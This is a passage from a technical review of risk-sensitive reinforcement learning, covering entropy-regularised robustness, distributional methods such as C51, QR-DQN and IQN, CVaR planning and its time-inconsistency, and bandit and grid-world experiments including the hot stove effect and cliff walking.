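The protection covers only modest errors in the rewards. At α = 1, no permitted change can lower the value of any of the three actions by more than 1.10. If the designer clips rewards and uses α = 1, the guarantee for the clipped problem is 0.59, but the policy earns only 0.56 on the true rewards because those rewards lie just outside the permitted set. If the hazard's true loss is a million, clipping still produces the same policy, and its true average reward is about −4,900.

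The guarantee also depends on how the bonus is defined. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that with plain entropy, it covers only increases in reward. Plain entropy gives the three-action agent a soft value of 2.31, more than any action is worth, so the opponent has to raise the rewards for the agent to earn that much. Measuring entropy relative to a uniform policy subtracts ln 3 and gives 1.21. In a single choice, both definitions produce the same policy and differ only in the guaranteed value.

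### Protection against changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine also prove a result about changes to the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine the next state. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises a lower bound on its worst-case return, but only if it trains on a different reward:

r̄ = (1/T) ln r + H(s′ | s, a)

Here T is the length of the episode, r must be positive, and the last term is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm penalizes low rewards heavily, as a risk-averse utility function would. The entropy term rewards the agent for entering unpredictable situations, which should be harder for an opponent to exploit.

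This term can produce strange choices. Suppose episodes last ten steps and every reward is 1, except that one action leads to a coin flip that either leaves a single later reward at 1 or cuts it to 0.01. The flip can only lower the return, but it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the modified reward, while the possible loss subtracts only about 0.23 on average. An agent trained on r̄ therefore prefers the flip. The theorem still holds, because raising a lower bound does not always raise the return.

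If every state is equally unpredictable, the entropy term is constant and a designer can ignore it. Otherwise, the term is hard to estimate, as Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge. They also caution that their set of permitted changes differs from the standard sets and that the protection requires a fairly high temperature. However, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) found that some entropy helped simulated controllers trained on altered rewards, but too much hurt them.

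### Separate controls for randomness and risk

A designer who wants both exploration and caution can set them separately. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, replace the KL divergence in Levine's derivation with a family of divergences that has an adjustable parameter. That parameter turns out to be the β of entropic risk. The agent still chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), but it now values chance by

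Q(s, a) = r − (1/β) ln E[exp(−βV(s′))]

As β approaches −1 this becomes exact inference, and as β approaches 0 it becomes the neutral soft agent. For the three actions, with α = 1, the policies are:

| Attitude to chance | Safe | Hazard | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking, β = −1 (exact inference) | under 0.00001% | under 0.00001% | almost 100% |
| Neutral, β = 0 | 16% | 10% | 74% |
| Averse, β = 1 | 60% | almost 0% | 40% |

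The averse agent still explores, but it spreads its choices over the two actions that cannot lose.

Ito and Kashima also prove that in a deterministic environment, the same policy is best for every β above −1. An action with a lower value has a lower probability and so earns a larger entropy bonus, which exactly offsets the difference in value. The sum of reward and bonus is therefore the same whichever action the agent draws, so its own randomness adds no risk to what it is maximizing. The reward alone can still vary with the draw, and a designer who cares only about reward is exposed to that variation.

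Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) reach a similar separation by a different method in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*. Their agent chooses both a policy and an imagined version of the environment, and incurs separate KL penalties for departing from a reference policy and from the true dynamics. The weight on the policy penalty controls randomness, while the weight on the dynamics penalty controls the attitude to risk. The sign of this second weight determines whether the imagined environment is more or less favorable than the real one.

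Setting the two weights equal, with a more favorable environment, gives exact inference again. The equation for exp(V/α) becomes linear, so an engineer can estimate values by simulating the reference policy and averaging the exponentials of the returns. Bhole and colleagues show that the linearity and this estimation method require equal weights, so a designer who wants a risk-neutral or cautious agent in a random environment has to give them up.

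Training for caution can cause numerical problems, because exponentials of large returns can overflow or vary widely between updates. Ito and Kashima trained controllers to swing up a pendulum of length 1 and then tested them on lengths of 1.25 and 1.5. The more risk-averse controllers lost less performance on the longer pendulums, but training failed once the magnitude of β exceeded about 0.03. The usable range of β depends on the scale of the costs, so here too a designer has to choose β and the reward scale together. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) avoid representing the exponential values directly, and report more stable updates and reliable risk-sensitive behaviour in harder simulated control tasks.

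## Theory: when learning the whole return distribution changes behaviour

An agent with an entropy bonus still rates each action by an average. Distributional reinforcement learning replaces that average with the probability of every possible return, so the agent can tell the hazard from a sure reward of 0. Whether this changes its choices depends on how it stores the distribution and how it uses it.

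### From an average to a distribution

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the Bellman equation so that it keeps the whole distribution of returns:

G(s, a) ~ R + γG(s′, a′)

The sign ~ means both sides have the same probability distribution. The reward R, the next state s′ and the return from there may all be random. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 1 and then takes the long shot. Discounting shrinks the prize from 20 to 18 and the reward adds 1 to every outcome, so the return is 19 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise.

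If the agent's policy is fixed, repeating this update converges to the true return distribution. If the agent is also improving its policy, the averages still converge but the distributions may not. Bellemare and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain 0 and a coin flip between +1 and −1. Both average 0, so a risk-neutral agent can keep switching between them, and the distribution it learns switches too.

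Their agent, C51, stores each distribution as probabilities on 51 evenly spaced returns, or bins, from −10 to +10. When a return falls between two bins, the agent splits the probability between them so that the average stays the same. For example, the safe action's +0.5 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.75 and 0.8 with probability 0.25. This makes a guaranteed reward look slightly uncertain, and the added spread can build up over many steps. C51 often learned nearly bell-shaped distributions in deterministic Atari games, which Bellemare and colleagues attributed to the bins. A designer who applied a risk measure to such distributions would penalize risk that does not exist.

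QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the returns that go with them. With ten estimates, it learns the returns, called quantiles, that the agent falls below 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% of the time. In the simplest version, a return above the estimate for level u raises the estimate by u times the step size, and a return below it lowers the estimate by 1 − u times the step size. At the 5% level, a return below the estimate therefore moves it 19 times as far as a return above it, and the estimate settles where only 5% of returns lie below it.

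*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) extended this method. Its network, IQN, takes any level u as input and outputs the return at that level, so the agent doesn't need a fixed list of levels.

### Why the default is still neutral

C51 and QR-DQN both choose the action with the highest average return. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) asked whether learning the distribution changes such an agent's choices. They compared two learners given the same experiences, one storing average returns and the other storing return distributions. They proved that if both use tables and start with the same averages, their averages stay identical after every update, so agents that choose by these averages behave identically. The result also holds for agents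 that store distributions in bins, as long as the bins span every possible return.

In the three-action example, such an agent represents the hazard's possible loss of 99 but still assigns the hazard a value of 0 and the long shot a value of 2. A test on a 12-by-12 grid confirmed the equivalence. With the same random seed, a distributional learner that followed the theory performed exactly like an ordinary one.

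The equivalence can fail in neural networks because learning a distribution changes the features that the earlier layers develop. On two standard control tasks, Lyle and colleagues found that distributional methods with fixed features did no better than an ordinary learner. With a small neural network, a version of C51 generally did better, although both eventually reached the same level on the pole-balancing task. C51's high Atari scores are therefore not evidence that it has a different attitude to risk.

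### When the representation loses a tail

The proof for bins requires them to span a wide enough range, and C51's range is often too narrow. With rewards between −1 and +1 and γ = 0.99, returns can lie between −100 and +100, but C51 treats everything above +10 as +10 and everything below −10 as −10. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that this makes all extreme returns equivalent.

If the rewards themselves are unclipped, C51's range changes the three actions' values to

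Hazard: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

Safe: 0.5

Long shot: 0.1 × 10 = 1

The agent still picks the long shot, but it now prefers the hazard to safe. As with value compression, the effect depends on what else the agent expects to receive. If a guaranteed 10 follows every action, without discounting, the long shot and safe are both worth 10 and the hazard is worth 9.8. The agent then avoids the hazard but is indifferent between the long shot and safe, because it can't represent any further gain.

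Quantiles have no fixed range, but they can miss rare outcomes. If an agent has 20 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at the 2.5% level. The hazard's loss occurs 1% of the time, so all 20 estimates settle at +1 and the agent prefers the hazard to safe. With 51 quantiles, the lowest level is just under 1%, so one estimate settles at −99 and the average is about −0.96. With 100 quantiles, the average is exactly 0. The proof by Lyle and colleagues does not cover quantile regression, and this example shows why an agent that averages its quantiles may not be neutral about rare disasters.

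Instead of using a fixed list, IQN draws quantile levels at random for each decision, so its average is correct in the long run but not every time. If the agent draws 32 levels, it has about a 72% chance of drawing none from the lowest 1%. When that happens, it values the hazard at +1 and prefers it to the safe option. Even with a perfect network, it would therefore choose the hazard about 72% of the time.

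### Distorting the quantiles

A designer can also use the distribution to give the agent a risk attitude on purpose. A distortion risk measure averages the quantiles after shifting their levels with a function d:

Distorted value = ∫₀¹ q_{d(u)} du

Here q_u is the return that the agent falls below with probability u. Setting d(u) = u gives the ordinary average. Setting d(u) = 0.1u counts only the lowest tenth of the quantiles, which gives the CVaR of the worst 10%. IQN makes this easy because the designer only has to change which levels the agent samples when it compares actions.

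CVaR ignores everything outside the chosen tail, but other distortions keep every outcome in view. Take d(u) = u², which pushes all levels downwards. The hazard's loss now counts whenever u² is below 0.01, which happens when u is below 0.1. The distortion therefore raises the loss's weight from 1% to 10%:

Hazard: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−99) = −9

The long shot wins only when u² is above 0.9, so the win's weight drops from 10% to about 5.1%, and the gamble is worth about 1.03. The distortion d(u) = 1 − (1 − u)² raises each level by as much as u² lowers it.

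| Action | Neutral, d(u) = u | Averse, d(u) = u² | Seeking, d(u) = 1 − (1 − u)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hazard | 0 | −9 | 0.499 |
| Long shot | 2 | 1.03 | 6.32 |

The averse distortion gives the hazard as low a value as the CVaR of the worst 10% does, but an agent using the distortion still picks the long shot, which has a value of 0 under that CVaR. This may suit a designer who wants the agent to avoid disasters but still take some gambles that usually fail.

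Distortion measures change the weights of outcomes, whereas a utility function changes how much each outcome is worth. Like CVaR, distortion measures scale in proportion to the payoffs, so discounting doesn't weaken the risk aversion they produce, although it does weaken entropic risk aversion. An agent that applies a risk-averse distortion to a single gamble is equally cautious whether the gamble comes at step 1 or step 1,000.

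### Optimistic explorers, pessimistic critics and unequal surprises

Some agents use the distribution to decide what to explore. An agent that rates actions by their upper quantiles tries those that might turn out well. If it averages the top half of the distribution, it values the long shot at 4, the hazard at 1 and safe at 0.5. The hazard's score would stay the same however large its possible loss.

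Dabney and colleagues stress that a return distribution describes randomness in the environment, not the agent's ignorance about it. This rule treats the two as the same. The long shot's returns vary just as much after a million tries, so an agent that explores by upper quantiles will keep choosing it for its spread. If the finished agent is supposed to be risk-neutral, the designer has to phase out the optimism during training.

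Designers usually make an agent pessimistic through its critic, the part that estimates how good or costly its actions are. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a separate critic for safety costs and samples only the upper quantiles of cost. Suppose the hazard's loss is a safety cost of 99 and the designer sets a limit of 5. An ordinary critic estimates the average cost, 0.99, which is within the limit, so the agent can take the hazard. If the critic instead averages the worst 10% of costs, its estimate is 9.9 and the agent must avoid the hazard.

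A learner can also acquire a risk attitude without storing a distribution, through Mihatsch and Neuneier's unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises. With κ = 0.5, which gives bad surprises more weight, its estimate for the hazard falls to −1.94. With κ = −0.5, good surprises get more weight, and the estimate settles where

1.5 × 0.99 × (1 − m) = 0.5 × 0.01 × (m + 99)

This gives m ≈ 0.66, so the agent prefers the hazard to the safe option. The same bias could arise by accident. An agent that replays better-than-expected outcomes from memory three times as often as worse-than-expected ones learns as if κ were −0.5, even if it uses the same learning rate for both.

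QR-DQN also weights good and bad surprises unequally when it learns each quantile. But its quantile levels are evenly spaced, so each estimate that gives more weight to bad surprises is matched by one that gives equally more weight to good ones. Averaging the estimates removes the bias, apart from the problem of missed tails.

Conversely, risk aversion can look like slow learning. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) simulated learners deciding when to abandon an option that had stopped giving rewards. A risk-neutral learner switched to the alternative on trial 10. Three increasingly risk-averse learners with the same learning rate switched on trials 11, 12 and 13, because they knew less about the alternative. A risk-neutral model fitted to such choices underestimated the learning rate.

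### Why a cautious agent can abandon its own plan

*Static* CVaR is the CVaR of the whole return, measured from the start. An agent can try to maximise it by learning the distribution of the remaining return in each state and always picking the action with the best CVaR. This works when there is only one choice to make, but it can fail with as few as two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of quantile sampling more generally, as a way to get policies that maximise the chosen risk measure.

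Gagne and Dayan give an example in which the agent wants the best CVaR for the worst 10% of cases. At state A, it can accept a sure loss of 4 or take a route that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. If the agent plans to gamble at B, its worst 10% of cases consist of 9% that pay +1 and 1% that pay −2:

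CVaR = (0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 2)/0.1 = 0.7

If the agent plans to take the sure 0, its CVaR is 0, compared with 0.7 if it plans to gamble, so it sets out intending to gamble. But if it reaches B and calculates again, the worst 10% of the gamble is −2, so it takes the sure 0. The CVaR of its actual behaviour is therefore 0.

Like the hyperbolic discounter, the agent is time-inconsistent because it doesn't carry out its own plan. Reaching B is the worst 10% of cases, so an agent that maximises its average return in those cases should be risk-neutral at B. Gagne and Dayan explain that the agent can keep to its plan by changing the fraction of cases it averages over, here from 10% at A to 100% at B. In this example, static CVaR requires the agent to become less risk-averse after bad luck, which some designers may dislike.

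A *nested* measure avoids the inconsistency by applying CVaR to the next state's CVaR instead of to the full distribution. The agent's evaluation at A then accounts for its later choice of the sure 0 at B. But pessimism compounds with each step. In an extended version of the example, both actions at B also carry a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing 5, and three further random steps reveal whether the loss occurs. Each nested step considers only the worst 10% of outcomes, so the agent treats the loss of 5 as certain. It therefore accepts the sure loss of 4 at A to avoid an overall 1-in-10,000 risk of losing 5.

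Lim and Malik (2022) prove in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that choosing the best CVaR afresh at each step can miss both the static and the nested optimum. Suppose an agent considers the worst 40% of cases. A coin flip either gives it 1 and ends the episode or leads to a choice between a sure 0.1 and a second coin flip for 1 or 0. The worst 40% of outcomes from the second flip are all 0, so the agent takes the 0.1, and the CVaR of its whole return is 0.1. This misses the static optimum, because an agent that always flipped again would end with 0 only a quarter of the time, for a CVaR of 0.15/0.4 = 0.375.

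Now suppose it must choose at the start between a sure 0.1 and a gamble that pays 0 only if both flips go badly. It uses the full return distribution, so it takes the gamble, which has a CVaR of 0.375. A nested agent would take the sure 0.1, because it would value the second flip, and therefore the whole gamble, at 0. This time the agent's choice is suboptimal under the nested objective.

The three approaches can lead to different behaviour. Gagne and Dayan calculated the best policies for a grid with a reward of +3 for reaching a goal on the right, −2 for taking an exit on the left and −15 for falling into lava along the bottom. Each move could knock the agent down a row, and moves towards the goal were twice as likely to do so. When the agents planned for the worst 18% of cases, the one that kept to its original plan headed for the goal from every square. The one that recalculated at each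 step set out for the goal but turned back if it was knocked down. The nested agent went straight to the exit. At much higher or lower levels of caution, the three behaved more alike.

An agent may also change its risk level for other reasons. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* adjusts it according to how unfamiliar the current state seems, and reports up to seven times fewer failures in simulated locomotion. However, this is not a method for optimizing static CVaR.

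### Adding the running total to the state

An agent can pursue static CVaR consistently if it remembers how much it has earned. The method comes from work by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott in 2011 and uses another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_α(G) = max over c of [c − (1/α) E[max(c − G, 0)]]

Here c is a target, and max(c − G, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return G falls below it. For any given target, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall. To do this, it must track the current state and the remaining target. After a reward r, the remaining target becomes (c − r)/γ, where dividing by γ offsets the discounting of later rewards.

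With a target of 1, the agent in Gagne and Dayan's example now sticks to its plan and gambles at B. The sure 0 misses the target by 1, while the gamble misses it by 3 with probability 0.1, an average of 0.3. The formula gives 1 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.7, the best possible CVaR.

The designer still has to find the right target. Lim and Malik describe a procedure that alternates between finding the best policy for the current target and setting the target to the α-quantile of that policy's returns. This procedure can get stuck at a poor target. If the target is 0, the agent takes the sure 0 at B, and the 10% quantile of its returns is also 0. The target therefore stays at 0, and the procedure stops at a CVaR of 0 without finding the plan worth 0.7.

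*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Ávila Pires and colleagues, instead searches a grid of possible targets. They prove that this comes as close as desired to the best CVaR if the grid is fine and wide enough and the policy is accurate enough. Their agent adds a quantity called the stock to the environment's state. The stock is the reward earned so far minus the target, rescaled for discounting. The agent learns a separate return distribution for each combination of environment state and stock.

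This makes the problem larger, because the agent has to learn what to do in each state for many different running totals. Lim and Malik propose a compromise that tracks the remaining target but stores only one distribution for each state and action. They prove that this method can carry out the best policy if that policy does not depend on past rewards and the agent has already learned the right distributions. Whether learning always leads to those distributions is an open question.

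### Which objectives the running total can handle

Without the stock, distributional planning can optimise only linear and exponential utilities, even with no discounting and a fixed time limit, according to a 2024 result by Marthe and colleagues that Ávila Pires and colleagues cite. With the stock, it can optimise every expected utility in that setting. Discounting narrows the range again, because multiplying outcomes by γ must not change their ranking. Tasks without a time limit also require that a small change in the return cause only a proportionally small change in utility.

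The table shows where the guarantees hold for an agent that knows its state and stock.

| Objective | Time limit, no discounting | Time limit, discounting | No time limit, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average shortfall from a target (used for CVaR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No |
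| Highest chance of beating a target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest chance of beating a target by a fixed margin | Yes | No | No |
| Exponential utility (entropic risk) | Yes | No | No |

Entropic risk fails under discounting because the agent also needs to know the time step. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that tracking the running total and the discount weight separately may remove this restriction.

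Maximising the chance of beating a target can also fail because of how the agent breaks ties. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 at any time or wait, and it wants the highest probability of a return above zero. Waiting one step doesn't lower that probability if the agent takes the reward later, because even a heavily discounted reward is positive. Waiting is therefore tied with acting at every step, and an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never collects the reward.

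With a time limit and no discounting, the method can also handle some objectives that no expected utility can express. An example is a rule under which any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable, whether 1% or 50%.

### How trained agents behaved on small grids

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network agent, DηN, by adding the stock as an input to QR-DQN. This let them change the goal after training without changing the network. They tested DηN on 4-by-4 grids, training it 30 times for each task and running each trained agent for 200 episodes per setting.

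In the simplest test, the agent had to earn a specified return by combining squares worth +2 and −1. For targets of 7, 3 and −8, its average returns were 6.95, 3.00 and −7.87. On another grid with γ = 0.5, it produced returns of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and smaller fractions by waiting before it collected a reward. It was using the discount factor to hit its target, though an observer could mistake the waiting for hesitation.

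The CVaR experiment had a safe exit worth 1 in one corner and an exit worth 3 in another, next to squares that gave a penalty of 2 half the time. The same trained agent took the safe exit when it maximised its average return over a small fraction of worst cases, and chose the riskier exit more often as that fraction increased. Sometimes it reached neither exit. Errors in its estimates could make the expected shortfall from its target return zero for every action, so it moved at random. The remaining target, divided by γ at each step, then grew until the agent could no longer reach it.

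They also trained the agent to maximise the average of its best cases. It could walk through three squares that each paid 1.5 or 0 with equal odds, or take a route that paid 1 three times. When the average covered the best 10% of cases or fewer, the agent tried for the maximum of 4.5 and got it about one time in eight. It earned nothing in only about 3% of episodes, although the riskiest route pays nothing one time in eight, because after a failed gamble it sometimes reached a safe square by chance rather than out of caution. It could no longer beat its target, so every action looked equally good and it moved at random.

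The last grid test shows how estimation errors can create an unintended attitude to risk. The agent had to finish quickly without letting its total reward fall below a limit, with a penalty for any shortfall. The quickest route took three steps and gave a total reward of about −6. That route satisfied a limit of −7, and the agent took 3.4 steps on average when the penalty weight was 50, but 6.0 when it was 500. With a limit of 0, which a five-step route could satisfy, the same increase in weight raised the average from 5.9 steps to 12.1.

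An agent with accurate estimates would have behaved almost the same under both weights. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that a large weight magnifies small errors in the predicted shortfall, so the trained agent keeps a needless safety margin. Raising a penalty to rule out violations may therefore also make an agent avoid harmless routes.

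## Experiments in bandits and small grid worlds

In the last grid test, errors in an agent's estimates made it needlessly cautious. Much simpler learners can also become cautious because their choices determine what they learn about. Bandits and small grids are useful for studying this effect because the experimenter sets the odds and so knows what a risk-neutral agent would do.

### Caution that nobody asked for

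In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied ε-greedy, a widely used learning rule. The learner tracks each action's average reward. With probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest average. The rule has no explicit term for risk, but if the learner chooses repeatedly between a sure 0 and an even bet on +1 or −1, and ε slowly decays to zero, the probability that it picks the sure 0 tends to one.

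The cause is biased sampling. If ε is 0.1, the learner takes the bet in 95% of rounds while the bet's average is above zero, so an overestimate is soon corrected. Once the average is below zero, the learner takes the bet in only 5% of rounds, and an underestimate takes about 19 times as long to correct. The learner therefore underestimates the bet most of the time.

The bet's running total is a random walk that moves quickly above zero and slowly below it. If p = ε/2 is the chance of taking the bet when its average is negative, then for a constant ε the long-run chance of taking the bet is

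√(p(1 − p))

This is 22% at ε = 0.1, 7% at 0.01 and 2% at 0.001. Haupt and Narayanan call a learner risk-neutral if it ends up choosing equally good actions equally often, which here would mean 50%.

Their theorem requires ε to fall to zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring. For example, ε can be 1/t in round t, but not 1/t². One of the best actions must give a fixed reward, and the rewards of the other actions must have continuous distributions that are symmetric around their means. The result also holds for bets on ±1.

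Simulations with 100 runs per setting suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. The learner was still risk-averse when the risky rewards were asymmetric. When every action had random rewards, it preferred less risky actions but did not settle on one completely. In another test, the learner favoured a certain reward of 0 for a long time, even though the risky action gave rewards between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1. With ε = 1/t, the learner makes only about 14 random choices in the first million rounds, so it has few chances to correct estimates lowered by early bad luck.

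In Haupt and Narayanan's main example, a lender that learns from repayments could turn down applicants from a group with more variable credit histories, even if those applicants are as likely to repay as anyone else.

### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists and biologists found this mechanism well before machine-learning researchers proved it for ε-greedy. According to *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, a study of house sparrows, James March showed in a 1996 paper that learners who stop exploring unsuccessful options can gradually become risk-averse. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

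Denrell and March argue that people and organisations can seem to dislike risk and novelty simply because they repeat what has worked. Learning more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory weakens the effect, because the learner is then more likely to retry an option that began badly. But such a learner also sticks with bad options for longer. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell later extends the theory to learners that sample a disliked option less often instead of dropping it.

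In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) tested the idea with simulated bumblebees. In earlier experiments, real bumblebees made about 85% of their visits to flowers that always held 2 µl of nectar, rather than to flowers that averaged the same amount but held 6 µl in a third of cases and none in the rest. The usual explanation was a concave utility function for nectar. Niv and colleagues left out this function and used a genetic algorithm to evolve learning rules over 500 generations, selecting only for the amount of nectar gathered.

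The evolved bees preferred a flower with a constant 0.5 µl to one with 1 µl half the time. The constant flower had also been the better one during their evolution, which might have explained the preference. Niv and colleagues therefore evolved new populations with two constant flowers, one with 0.8 µl and one with 0.3 µl. These bees had never encountered a variable flower, but they avoided it too.

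The bees' learning rate helps explain this. At the evolved rate of about 0.8, each visit moves the estimate 80% of the way to the latest result. One empty flower cuts an estimate of 1 to 0.2, well below the constant flower's 0.5, so the bee is unlikely to return and correct the estimate. Niv and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how bees choose, visits to the variable flower stay below 50% at any learning rate and become rarer as the rate rises. Fast learning still helped these bees because the better flower changed during their lives.

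### Two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan's first remedy gives more weight to rewards from actions the learner was unlikely to take. The learner divides each reward by √π before averaging, where π is the probability with which it took the action. With ε = 0.1, the reward from a bet it does not currently favour is multiplied by about 4.5, which makes up for the estimate's slow movement below zero.

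Statisticians would normally divide by π instead, because this gives an unbiased estimate of the average reward. But in Haupt and Narayanan's simulations it made the learner risk-seeking. Each result below zero now counts 20 times, so a single win can lift the total far above zero, where losses subtract only about 1 each. The random-walk calculation gives these long-run figures for a sure 0 against the ±1 bet:

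| What the learner averages | Chance of taking the bet, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Reward | 22% |
| Reward divided by √π | 50% |
| Reward divided by π | 78% |

An unbiased estimate of each action's value is therefore not enough to make a learner's choices risk-neutral. The proof for the √π correction covers only two actions and requires exploration to fade more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the correction failed when exploration faded as 1/t or when a third, worse action was available.

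The other remedy is optimism. The learner adds a bonus to each action's average:

ρ√(ln t / N)

where N is the number of times it has tried the action and ρ sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 rounds with ρ = 2, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.66, and one tried 990 times gets 0.17. The ±1 bet can't average less than −1, so however unlucky it has been, the learner will try it again. Haupt and Narayanan prove that this restores neutrality among any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough. A ρ of 2 worked in their simulations, but 0.02 was too small.

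### Measuring a chosen risk attitude

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a risk attitude on purpose and then measured it. Their rule multiplies each prediction error δ by

2/(1 + exp(βδ))

With a positive β, good surprises count for less than bad ones. (Delétang and colleagues use the opposite sign.) They prove that for normally distributed rewards, the estimate settles at the mean minus β/2 times the variance, which is exactly the entropic risk. With uniformly distributed rewards, the estimates differed from the entropic values but still fell steadily as β rose.

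They trained five agents, with β from −1 to 1, on randomly drawn two-armed bandits. One arm paid a fixed amount and the other a normally distributed reward with a variance of 0.5. In this process, called meta-training, each agent had a memory and played each bandit for 20 rounds, so it could learn a general strategy for exploring new ones.

The risk premium is the average reward an agent will give up for certainty. For a single choice between these arms, the rule implies a premium of β/4, or 0.25 for the most risk-averse agent and −0.25 for the most risk-seeking one. On the last round, the agents' premiums mostly moved in the expected direction as β changed. But the two risk-averse agents also chose partly at random over a wide range of payoffs, and Delétang and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

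The agent with β = 0 was slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to noisy exploration during training, but they did not test that explanation. The hot stove effect could also explain it. Even a player that perfectly maximises its average winnings will abandon the risky arm after enough bad results, so it could look slightly risk-averse on the last round.

The same learning rule changed the routes agents took across a windy grid. Each agent had 25 steps to reach a reward of 1, and it lost 1 for every step in water. On half of the steps, the wind pushed it in a random direction. Risk-averse agents took the longest route, away from the water, while risk-seeking agents walked right beside it. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return. The most risk-averse agent spent the least time in the water but sometimes failed to reach the goal.

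### Rigged odds and unfamiliar marbles

An agent can also learn a risk attitude from its training environment. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) kept the learning rule the same but changed the odds of different outcomes during training. To make an agent risk-averse, the environment drew several possible outcomes at each step and selected among them with odds that favoured those the agent valued least. The environment thus acted as a real version of the imaginary opponent behind entropic risk. At a strength of 1, applying this change in odds exactly would make an even bet on ±1 win only 12% of the time, for an average of −0.76. An agent that maximises its average reward in such an environment learns to avoid variable outcomes.

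In the test, which used fair odds, agents chose between an urn of ten white marbles, worth nothing, and an urn that mixed white marbles with green ones worth +1 and red ones worth −1. When agents could see the contents, those trained in a hostile environment usually chose the white urn, while those trained in a friendly one favoured the mixed urn.

The agent trained without rigging was almost, but not completely, neutral. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that random variation in training or overestimated values might explain the deviation. The agent saw the contents and chose only once, so it could not have been reacting to bad luck earlier in the test.

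In another version, agents had to learn the urns' contents over 20 draws. The neutral and averse agents always began with the urn whose marbles were all the same colour, because one draw reveals everything about that urn, which helps with all the later choices. An experimenter who looked only at first choices would have mistaken this information-gathering for risk aversion. These agents' behaviour became fairly stable after about eight draws.

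Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to respond to ambiguity, where the odds or payoffs are unknown. They first trained 20 agents on urns of red, white and green marbles. Another agent then learned to choose using only the average of the 20 agents' value estimates and how much those estimates disagreed. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 agents had never seen. The final test added yellow marbles, which were new to all the agents, and the 20 agents disagreed more when an urn contained more of them. The choosing agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had been worth −1 in its training, and sought out such urns if blue marbles had been worth +1 or +2.

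Similar agents on a grid collected more or fewer unfamiliar grey marbles depending on the value of the blue ones they had met earlier. The agents trained to avoid novelty also collected slightly fewer of the green marbles they had learned were good. The agents learned how to respond to novelty from only one earlier kind, so their response would work poorly if the next kind had the opposite effect.

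In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) instead built the risk attitude into the objective. Their agent considers several possible versions of its environment and applies an exponential utility to its average return in each. On a small grid, risk-seeking agents explored too much and lost more reward while learning. Risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in the number of falls.

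### Cliff walking

Cliff walking tests whether an agent accounts for the randomness in its own actions. In the standard version, described in teaching material from Drake University, the agent loses 1 per step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, according to the online chapter *Temporal Difference Learning*, and the cliff runs along the bottom between the start and the goal. The route along the edge takes 13 steps, and a route one row further up takes 15.

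The experiment compares two learners that both explore with ε = 0.1. They differ only in the target towards which they move their estimates:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

SARSA: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning values each move as if the agent will always act perfectly afterwards, while SARSA includes the effect of the agent's random moves. Q-learning learns the route along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and earns more reward during training.

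The edge route includes ten squares beside the cliff, and on each the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off. It therefore has about a 22% chance of falling per crossing, for an average penalty of about 22. One row further up, a fall takes two slips, so the chance is below 1%, and the detour adds only two steps. The detour is worthwhile at any ε above roughly 0.8%.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) found the same two routes with ε = 0.3, which makes a fall on the edge route more likely than not. In a six-state example from UBC (2021), in which agents explored 20% of the time, Q-learning valued the safer first move at 19.1 and SARSA valued it at 6.8. SARSA's value includes the penalties that the agent's later random moves would bring.

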